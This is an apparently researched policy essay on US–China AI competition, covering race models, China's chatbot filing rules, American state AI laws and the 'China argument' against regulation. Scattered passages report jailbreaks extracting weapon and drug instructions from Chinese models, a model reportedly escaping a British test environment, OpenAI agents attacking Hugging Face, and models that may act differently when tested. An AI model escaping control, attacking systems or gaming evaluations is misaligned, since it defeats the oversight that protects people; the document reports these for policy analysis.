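Their formula for the most decisive race measures the leader's advantage on a scale where 1 is the performance a state would gain by dropping all its safety work. If losing to a rival is almost as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 0.9 out of 1), a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, one that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50 percent risk of disaster, and one that is only 0.09 ahead accepts a 90 percent risk. These figures suggest that news of a rival catching up could be dangerous, although they are not forecasts.

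Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in 1957. The American government gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public view, and then it hurried. Ignorance did harm in the missile race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately feared that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to their own 40, and by 1965 the United States had more than a thousand.

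Knowledge of a rival's safeguards, by contrast, can raise p in the assurance game above the level at which a government is willing to regulate. The race models described so far don't test this directly. The nearest evidence comes from *Racing to Ruin*, in which two firms develop a dangerous technology and each learns, after a delay, whether the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh use "trust" to mean the probability that the rival is rational and would stop under the right conditions, which is closer to confidence than to political trust.

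If such trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, there are two stable outcomes, in which rational firms either stop immediately or never stop. If it is high, a firm may be willing to stop first. At this level, doubling the odds that the rival is rational cuts the upper limit on the chance of an endless race to a quarter of its previous value.

Faster news of a rival's stop can make firms less willing to stop before it makes them more willing. In the paper's numerical example, a firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. So little trust can be enough for firms to stop because the example makes disaster very likely. If news of a stop takes three periods to arrive on average, both firms can stop together. If it takes one or two, neither stops, because each would rather keep going until it has seen the other stop. If it takes half a period,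 stopping first becomes worth the risk. A monitoring system that speeds up news only somewhat could therefore do more harm than having none, at least between rivals with little trust.

A second model by the same economists, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. In it, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing (holding back so that safety research can keep up) is stable when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. So some knowledge of a rival's capabilities is useful too, if only to detect cheating. Both papers are about companies, though the economists think the results might apply to the United States and China.

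It may be hard to share knowledge about safeguards without also revealing capabilities. If Beijing tells Washington that it held back a model because the model could design a pathogen, it reveals both the safeguard and the capability. Sheehan's advice for such cases is to discuss only the general approach to testing, which would partly avoid this problem.

### The case against racing, and the best reply

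In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. AGI is AI at least as able as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They start with payoffs that an advocate of racing would accept, then revise them in three steps. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

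| Outcome for one country | Advocates' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting a decisive lead | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision reflects separate dangers, including loss of control, misuse and a preventive war by a country that fears domination. Solving the technical problem of control would not remove the dangers of misuse or war. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because a test that reveals a danger does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models.

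The second revision is that the winner may gain less than assumed. A slightly better model may not let one country dominate another, and a large lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. AI might improve itself fast enough to create a large lead, but its owners would then be more likely to lose control of it.

The last revision adds what the two countries could gain by working together on safety. By then the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. Taken literally, the final numbers would justify holding back if a country saw more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would too.

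An advocate of racing can accept all of this and still want to race, because holding back alone remains the worst outcome in every column. If the rival will race anyway, most of the danger already exists. Joining in adds a little more danger but makes the rival less likely to end up dominant.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. They argue that no government can be certain of this, and that a country which races gives its rival a reason to do the same. They also denied that a race to AGI was under way, pointing to modest government investment and to the many advanced models that anyone could download. That judgement is less convincing now because, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts, by September 2026 Amodei was calling on developers to slow down, with support from other American AI leaders.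 This suggests that they saw a race among companies, if not between governments.

Their reply works against an official who is unsure about Beijing. It has less force against Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat whatever Washington does, and it assumes that Beijing would notice American restraint and respond to it. The case against racing is therefore strongest when it rests on doubt that a decisive lead is attainable, because that doubt doesn't depend on Beijing. If a lead is worth less than its advocates think, both c and g fall, and a country needs less confidence in its rival before it holds back.

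Threats could also reduce g. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each country deters the other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project. This requires each government to understand what would provoke an attack, though it doesn't require good will. If one government wrongly concluded that a data centre held a forbidden project and fired missiles at it, it could start a nuclear war.

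## Why China regulates AI and what its rules cover

China's rules on chatbots are probably the closest real example of a government regulating AI regardless of what its rival does. China began writing binding AI rules in 2021, when the United States had no comparable rules and had not promised any. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen national regulations since then and calls them the most burdensome in the world. This is hard to reconcile with Donald Trump's claim that China has no comparable restrictions.

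But the rules mostly deal with problems inside China. Beijing's reasons for writing them may not also lead it to control the dangers that other countries worry about most, such as models that escape their operators' control or help people build weapons.

### From news feeds to AI agents

Beijing has regulated one kind of product at a time.

| What the rules cover | In force since | Main harms that Beijing wanted to prevent |
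|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app shows each user | March 2022 | Banned content, addictive feeds, unfair treatment of customers and delivery workers |
| Synthetic media, such as deepfakes | January 2023 | Fraud and false news |
| Generative AI services for the public | August 2023 | Content that breaks China's information controls |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | People mistaking AI-made material for the real thing |
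| Companion chatbots | July 2026 | Emotional dependence, harm to children |
| AI agents | Regulators are still drafting a mandatory standard | Agents that exceed their authority or escape control |

The rules for companion chatbots apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt everyday tools such as tutoring bots. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a parent's consent to serve children under 14. If a user seems suicidal, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

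Another measure from April 2026 requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The measure's effect will depend on standards that official institutes have not yet written.

The safeguards for agents are less settled. In May three government bodies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tells developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In June a national standard gave agents digital identities. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes these as a way to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents.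 In November twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pact that calls for monitoring agents and cutting them off when they behave abnormally, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约* (2026).

The mandatory standard could matter more than any of these. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. But China does not yet require agents to pass any test like the one chatbots must pass.

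### How a chatbot gets its filing number

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether the rules apply. They do if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general-purpose chatbots.
2. It screens the training data for banned material. A technical document from 2024 told companies to check at least 4,000 samples by hand and required 96 percent of them to be acceptable.
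3. It asks the model thousands of questions on "sensitive" subjects, which Sheehan says range from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model has to answer at least 90 percent "correctly". The 2024 document also limited how many harmless questions a model could refuse, so a company couldn't pass by making its model refuse everything.
4. It applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Officials review the results, and the national office completes the filing.
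5. It launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

An app that merely connects to a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration.

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and local registrations for 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These figures count services and apps, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They don't show how many applicants gave up or were turned away by the regulator.

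China's AI rules cover services offered to the public in China. They do little to control how people abroad use Chinese models that they download and run on their own computers, and those are the copies that matter to other countries.

### Why Beijing wrote these rules

Sheehan says the main goal of the 2023 regulation was information control, and the text requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". The party wants information control for reasons unrelated to the United States.

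Official texts also give economic growth as an aim. The CAC's notice on the latest filings begins with promoting innovation, then mentions regulating the use of AI. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, Emmie Hine finds attempts throughout Chinese AI policy to balance economic development and social stability, which she calls the "twin miracles". The growth of AI has raised the stakes for both aims. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, and 10,740 companies worked on AI models, robots and related products, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026).

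Protecting minors seems to be a goal in its own right. Between the draft and the final version of the companion rules, officials relaxed several requirements for companies but tightened those protecting children.

Sheehan's account of how officials make the rules helps explain why the rules keep spreading to new subjects. Officials describe their method as "small, fast, flexible": they write narrow regulations quickly, reuse the tools of earlier ones, and leave many details to technical standards that companies and researchers help to shape. Regulators understood the technology only crudely when they first met companies about their algorithms in 2022, but they have learned a good deal from years of reviewing test results.

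This history is strong evidence for Sheehan's view that governments regulate for their own reasons. Beijing regulated without first asking the United States for any promise, and it added the labelling and companion rules while the Trump administration was trying to avoid regulation. In the earlier model's terms, the domestic benefit was large enough that expectations about the United States made no difference.

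It is weaker evidence about the most advanced models. The party gets nearly all the benefit when a chatbot doesn't criticise it, but much of the benefit of stopping a model from helping to design a pathogen goes to other countries. A party that worries about stability also has good reason to fear an epidemic or a blackout, but we can't infer from that how much it would do to prevent one.

Foreign opinion can also change Chinese rules without a bargain. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The government first praised the work and then, after an international outcry, punished him. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of human embryos and required central approval for research on human gene editing, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). Beijing got no promise from Washington in return, but narrow self-interest doesn't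 explain the change either, since China's reputation was at stake.

### How far China has got on frontier risks

By 2025 China had set up a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it mainly represented China abroad. It did not test models itself and imposed no binding requirements on developers. An official safety framework published in September 2025 warned about AI-assisted weapons and systems that copy themselves beyond human control, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it was not binding.

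Official attention has since grown. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", as Thorbecke reports. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned of advanced models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later the government issued version 3.0 of its framework, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

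But researchers who visited Shanghai's World AI Conference in July were more sceptical. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), they say regulators still focus mainly on content and leading companies treat safety as a matter of compliance.

Concordia AI's 2026 report, which Thorbecke cites, found that five of ten developers had published safety test results. A developer needed to do so for only one model in the past year to be counted. The other five may have tested privately, but unpublished results give no one in Washington any confidence.

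The 60 percent rise in monthly Chinese papers on frontier AI safety probably began from a low base. Concordia's database held just over 700 papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month nationwide. AI research in general was also growing quickly. More papers mean more people who can build safeguards, but they don't show that companies use those safeguards.

Chinese institutes also test models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 large models in seven areas of frontier risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. A think tank under the industry ministry has also found high risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that the think tank withheld most of the models' names. These results can show a foreign government that China has competent testers, which is the kind of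 confidence Sheehan hopes for, but not which models to worry about.

### What American tests of Chinese models found

The newest American results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the US Commerce Department. On 23 July 2026, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 is a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

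One test measured whether Kimi K3 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind the best American models but ahead of every other model that anyone can download. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In another test, evaluators gave it a foothold in a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later published the model's weights, so users can now run it on their own machines.

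Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. CAISI called the model's safeguards and security "mixed".

These results are more useful than the better-known figures from CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek models, because those figures are for an old model from one company. That model, R1-0528, did have serious failings. It obeyed malicious instructions twelve times as often as leading American models, and standard jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) worked on it 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models.

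Beijing distrusts such tests. Wang Lihong complained that some countries produce "misleading test reports" to discredit foreign AI, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. The suspicion has some basis. CAISI reported in spring 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap, and that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. In June, White House officials told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the halt either was brief or did not apply to every assessment.

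The finding that Kimi K3's safeguards failed is harder to dismiss because a second government took part and anyone with the weights can repeat much of the work. The model also reportedly broke out of a British test environment in August, so Wang's warning about models that do this applies to a Chinese product as well as to the American ones in the news.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is possible, and Dong makes a similar point about models that recognise when they are being tested. Passing more tests of the same kind can't answer this suspicion, so a Chinese company would have to give deeper access to its model and training, which is the access companies least want to give.

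### Whether enforcement matches the rhetoric

The sharpest criticism of China's record comes from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda. The group's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies.

Alex Colville, a researcher there, followed this up with his own tests in late 2025. He and his colleagues used a simple jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, and in about five minutes they got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make anthrax, fentanyl and explosives. OpenAI had long since closed the loophole, and it shut down the researchers' accounts after a single attempt.

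Colville, writing for the China Media Project, says that Chinese officials and companies often put other goals before safety. Local governments ignored environmental rules for decades in pursuit of growth. In 2025 a self-driving car company's test vehicle ran over two pedestrians a few months after the company entered the business, although China had safety standards for such cars. Beijing also promotes freely downloadable models even though criminals can download them too. Colville suspects that Beijing's talk of safety is partly meant for foreign audiences, and quotes an official commentary saying the safety framework will "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

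A defender of China can reply that weak safeguards are common elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Mistral came last even though the European Union regulates AI heavily, while American companies earned the best marks even though the United States has few binding rules. The number of rules in a country is therefore a poor guide to how safe its models are, which weakens the arguments of Chinese regulation's admirers and critics equally.

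The China Media Project's own research has shown that Chinese chatbots reliably avoid forbidden political subjects, so Colville's tests don't show that Beijing is unable to enforce its rules. Chatbots probably handle political subjects better than disguised dangerous requests because of what regulators check. A model can answer 90 percent of a fixed set of questions correctly and still comply with a dangerous request when someone disguises it. The CAC could require thorough tests for jailbreaks too, but so far it seems less interested in them.

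Chinese AI companies have shown signs of change since Colville wrote. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the maker of GLM had released its next model in stages, that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Kimi's developer had taken steps to curb cyberattacks. It isn't clear how much of this was due to regulators.

### Whether the rules slowed Chinese companies

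China's AI rules slowed some companies at first. Sheehan writes that some waited months in 2023 for permission to release a chatbot, and that others saw the requirements and moved into industrial uses of AI instead. China was already well behind the United States, and the gap looked likely to grow.

Instead, the American lead in AI narrowed. Chinese companies began to release models that could compete with American ones and ran more efficiently. DeepSeek's release of such a model in early 2025 caused American technology shares to lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Sheehan doesn't credit China's rules with this, because he thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than regulation. He thinks greater computing power and capital have helped American companies regain some of their lead over the past year.

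Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without the rules, though we can't observe that. But the rules don't seem to have held them back for long. At the end of June 2026 the CAC had 988 generative AI services on file, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Four months later it had 257 more, or about 64 a month. The rules also apply when a service reaches the public, so a company can keep training its next model while it waits for approval of the last one.

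This record tells us little about rules that would limit training itself, like those in the MIRI draft, because China has never tried them.

### Whether Beijing softened its rules to compete

Beijing has made some rules easier on industry. The draft rules for AI companions covered all "human-like" AI and required a human to take over the conversation in an emergency. The final version covers fewer services and lets companies choose other ways to intervene. Officials also renamed a chapter on "service regulation" so that its title begins with promoting the services.

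China has also held back from passing a general AI law. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted one, but articles in state media in April 2026 said that "conditions are not ripe" and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Legislators did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that grew cautious about binding rules after 2023 and relied more on updating its voluntary framework.

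Officials and commentators give mostly domestic reasons for softening the rules. They want economic growth and rules that companies can follow. The softening also looks a little like a race dynamic, and Singer and colleagues suggest that binding frontier rules could make Chinese developers less competitive. But not every change softened the rules. The final ethics measures dropped a phrase that would have excused organisations from setting up a committee if conditions didn't permit.

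Beijing seems to relax requirements that cost companies a lot and do little for the party's main concerns. Frontier safety could suffer if officials come to see it as expensive and remote. An American promise of strict rules might help slightly by making Chinese companies less afraid of falling behind, but there is little direct evidence that lighter American rules led Beijing to relax its own.

### What Beijing says it fears

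Chinese officials complain in public that Washington will use safety as an excuse to hold China back. They rarely complain that American AI rules are too light. In his July speech calling for human control of AI, Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Wang Lihong's list of five AI risks included "technological hegemony", meaning measures such as export controls. In Shanghai, Asia Society's researchers heard that these controls and the American blacklist now bother the Chinese more than tariffs do, and that removing companies from the blacklist was the most requested gesture of goodwill.

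Some of the people they met also argued that chip restrictions make AI less safe, because companies with too little computing power cut back on testing. Anyone who wants more chips has an interest in making this argument. It may be partly true, but a standard safety test takes far less computing power than training a model, so scarcity hardly explains why half of the leading developers published no test results. By late October, Beijing had also introduced new export controls of its own on AI, which weakens its general complaint about such controls.

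Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, came closer to complaining about American safeguards. In September he wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He was describing spillover, but he called for stronger security in general rather than stricter American rules.

Beijing might find safety talks less threatening if they gave Chinese testers equal standing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Lab and leads a new official working group on AI safety standards, has suggested that countries explore recognising each other's test results. Mutual recognition would partly address Wang's complaint about misleading reports. But each side would first have to accept that the other's laboratories are competent, and China would probably have to name the models that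 fail.

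## Why the United States regulates AI and how China is used as an argument against it

China's binding rules mostly govern chatbots and their output, and its guidance on the most dangerous models is voluntary. By contrast, California and New York have binding rules about the catastrophes that frontier models might cause, though Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

### What the states require, and why

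California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. In New York, state legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

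| Measure | What it asks of the largest developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |
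| FRONTIER Act | Disclose risks, undergo outside audits, report incidents | A House bill that one of its sponsors is rewriting |

In 2026 California considered who should check AI companies. SB 813 grew out of a proposal to have state-approved independent bodies verify that AI systems are safe. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors register with the state and to let people report auditors who misbehave. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

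The politicians behind these laws gave domestic reasons for them. Newsom said that SB 53 would protect Californians while letting the state's AI industry grow, and Hochul complained that the federal government was lagging. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a company's duties depend on what China does. Both are parallel regulation in Sheehan's sense, and their sponsors didn't need to decide whether Beijing is honest.

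Federal action has been looser. Trump issued an executive order on AI in 2026, and Sheehan argued that it would not hurt American competition with China. In September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which no court can enforce. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommends steps similar to Anthropic's earlier decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

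### Whether Washington has overridden the states

As of early December 2026, the federal government has not overridden state AI laws, although the Trump administration has tried for a year. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

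Congress does have that power. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a House draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting requirements for AI developers.

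The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to bring a bill to a vote, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. The state laws will therefore probably stand for some time.

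### The argument that rules at home hand the lead to China

When Trump took office in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed an advertisement to him that read "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the same message through newspaper advertisements and industry white papers. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes an assumption behind this message, shared by many American policymakers, that whoever first builds something like AGI wins because they can use it to gain a lasting advantage.

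Opponents of American AI regulation can accept that safety rules do some good and still argue that the delay they cause is too dangerous. In their view, advanced AI may decide which country has the stronger military and economy, and the American lead is so short that even a modest delay could use up much of it. If China took the lead, its government would face less pressure from courts, journalists and voters to handle the technology safely, and other countries might never catch up. They argue that a rule that makes American models a little safer could therefore make the world less safe by letting China build the most powerful model.

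How much force this has depends on what the rule does. Suppose the lead is eight months, as McGuire estimates.

- A duty to publish a safety plan costs some staff time and hardly touches the lead.
- A rule that every finished model must wait two months for testing cuts the lead in released models to six months. It stays at six, because companies can train the next model while the last one waits.
- A rule that slows American progress by a fifth keeps costing more. If China carried on at full speed, the lead would be gone in 40 months.

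The argument is therefore weak against the laws that states have passed, but strong against a long slowdown that only Americans observe. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that the rules safety advocates ask for would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, to about 9.8 to 1. This rough guess is little help in judging rules that take time rather than computing power, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

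Other policies probably matter much more to the American lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the administration, which warns about losing to China, had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Supporters say these sales keep China dependent on American technology, but a government that approves them can't easily claim that the lead is too fragile to withstand a safety plan.

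### Trump on guardrails

Trump uses the China argument more prominently than anyone. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, he conceded that some regulation was needed but said he worried about losing America's edge, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help with the risks. The next day he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

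By November he sounded different. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which CBS broadcast on 8 November, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them. But Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he ruled out any that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, and added, "China has no guardrails, by the way."

Taken literally, that claim is false, as China's filing rules for chatbots alone show. Douthat objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump answered that whatever Xi says is law there, conceding that Beijing can restrain its companies whenever it likes.

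An American official could more accurately make the narrower claim that China has few binding rules like those in California's SB 53. California requires developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, and China does not. But this compares Chinese law with a state law that Trump's own task force exists to challenge.

Events in China don't easily explain the change between September and November. The Chinese rules were much the same and the contest was as close as before, but Congress had changed. Trump's talks with Xi in September may also have influenced him, but he made the offer when asked about working with Democrats. He hasn't said which guardrails he would accept, and Lautier remarks that the only ones Trump doesn't mind are those not yet written. The accord he signed in September is a partial exception, but it is voluntary.

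### Whether the argument changes what lawmakers do

The clearest evidence that the China argument has influenced regulation comes from Congress in 2024. Drawing on a news report from that year, Baker and colleagues write that technology lobbyists "appear to have reversed a push for regulation" by arguing that strict rules would give China the edge. In the following months, senior legislators of both parties opposed prominent safety proposals, and some cited competitiveness as a reason. The argument's effect is uncertain because Congress fails to pass most technology bills, for many reasons. But its influence is plausible, since legislators had been moving towards regulation and the lobbyists had money to spend on promoting the argument.

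California's SB 1047 was the best-known AI bill to fail in 2024, and China probably didn't decide its fate. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and build in a way to shut them down, and would have exposed developers to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care and disaster followed. Opponents warned that it would drive companies out of California, hurt developers of freely available models and weaken American competitiveness. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His veto message objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and did not mention China. The message may have left out his real reasons, but his signing of SB 53 a year later is better evidence. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors, and the China argument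 was stronger than before. SB 53 was a much lighter bill, however, since it dropped the liability and relied mainly on disclosure.

The first big attempt to pre-empt state AI laws came in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year ban on such laws into a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, its leading advocate, presented light regulation as the way to beat China. Opponents talked about children's safety, artists' rights and states' freedom to govern themselves. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senators who cared a great deal about China voted with the majority, so they must have thought that the other concerns mattered more or that the ban would do little to help beat China.

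Trump then turned to the courts. He opened Executive Order 14365 by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, but he also complained about the cost of following fifty different sets of rules and about state laws that, in his view, force ideology into AI models. The order had one apparent success, in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had delayed it once, so local businesses might have gotten a similar result without the lawsuit.

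A Republican bill in Utah fared worse. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who used to work at Google, proposed duties much like those in SB 53, and a House committee approved the bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. The White House could stop it largely because Utah's leaders belong to the president's party. Republican primary voters do not seem to have minded the bill, since four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote.

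The opposition lost in New York and Connecticut, however. In New York, a political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and other AI investors attacked Bores over the RAISE Act, warning that a patchwork of state laws would help China, but Hochul signed the act. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI law, complaining mainly about a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the association's president, Matt Schruers, gave examples of fragmentation unrelated to China at a panel in December, such as laws that require a company to check its users' ages while restricting the personal information it may keep.

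In these cases, the argument about China was probably important in Congress in 2024 and one of several arguments everywhere else. Industry would have opposed most of the bills without it. But the argument may still have done harm. The laws that passed mainly require companies to disclose information, and none of them makes a company stop training. Sponsors may have avoided stricter requirements partly because they expected opponents to bring up China, and voting records don't include bills that were never introduced. Legislators also haven't yet voted on a rule that would delay companies substantially, which is the kind of rule the argument is strongest against.

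### Whether Americans want rules that China doesn't match

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological strength, surveyed about 3,100 adults. Eighty percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

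But the question left out what China would do, so some respondents may have imagined a slowdown everywhere rather than only in the United States. In November 2026 an NBC exit poll, which Lau and colleagues cite, found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The result shows that these voters care about the subject but not which rules they want, and it groups people who fear runaway AI with people who are angry about a data centre near their home.

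Neither poll tests whether support depends on China adopting similar rules. A test could describe the same safety law to all respondents, tell a random half that China had adopted a similar one and the other half that China had refused, and compare the answers. If support barely differed, politicians would have little reason to fear acting first. Varying the law would also help, because people might support requiring safety plans whatever China does but oppose holding back models unless China does too.

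### A slowdown with a condition attached

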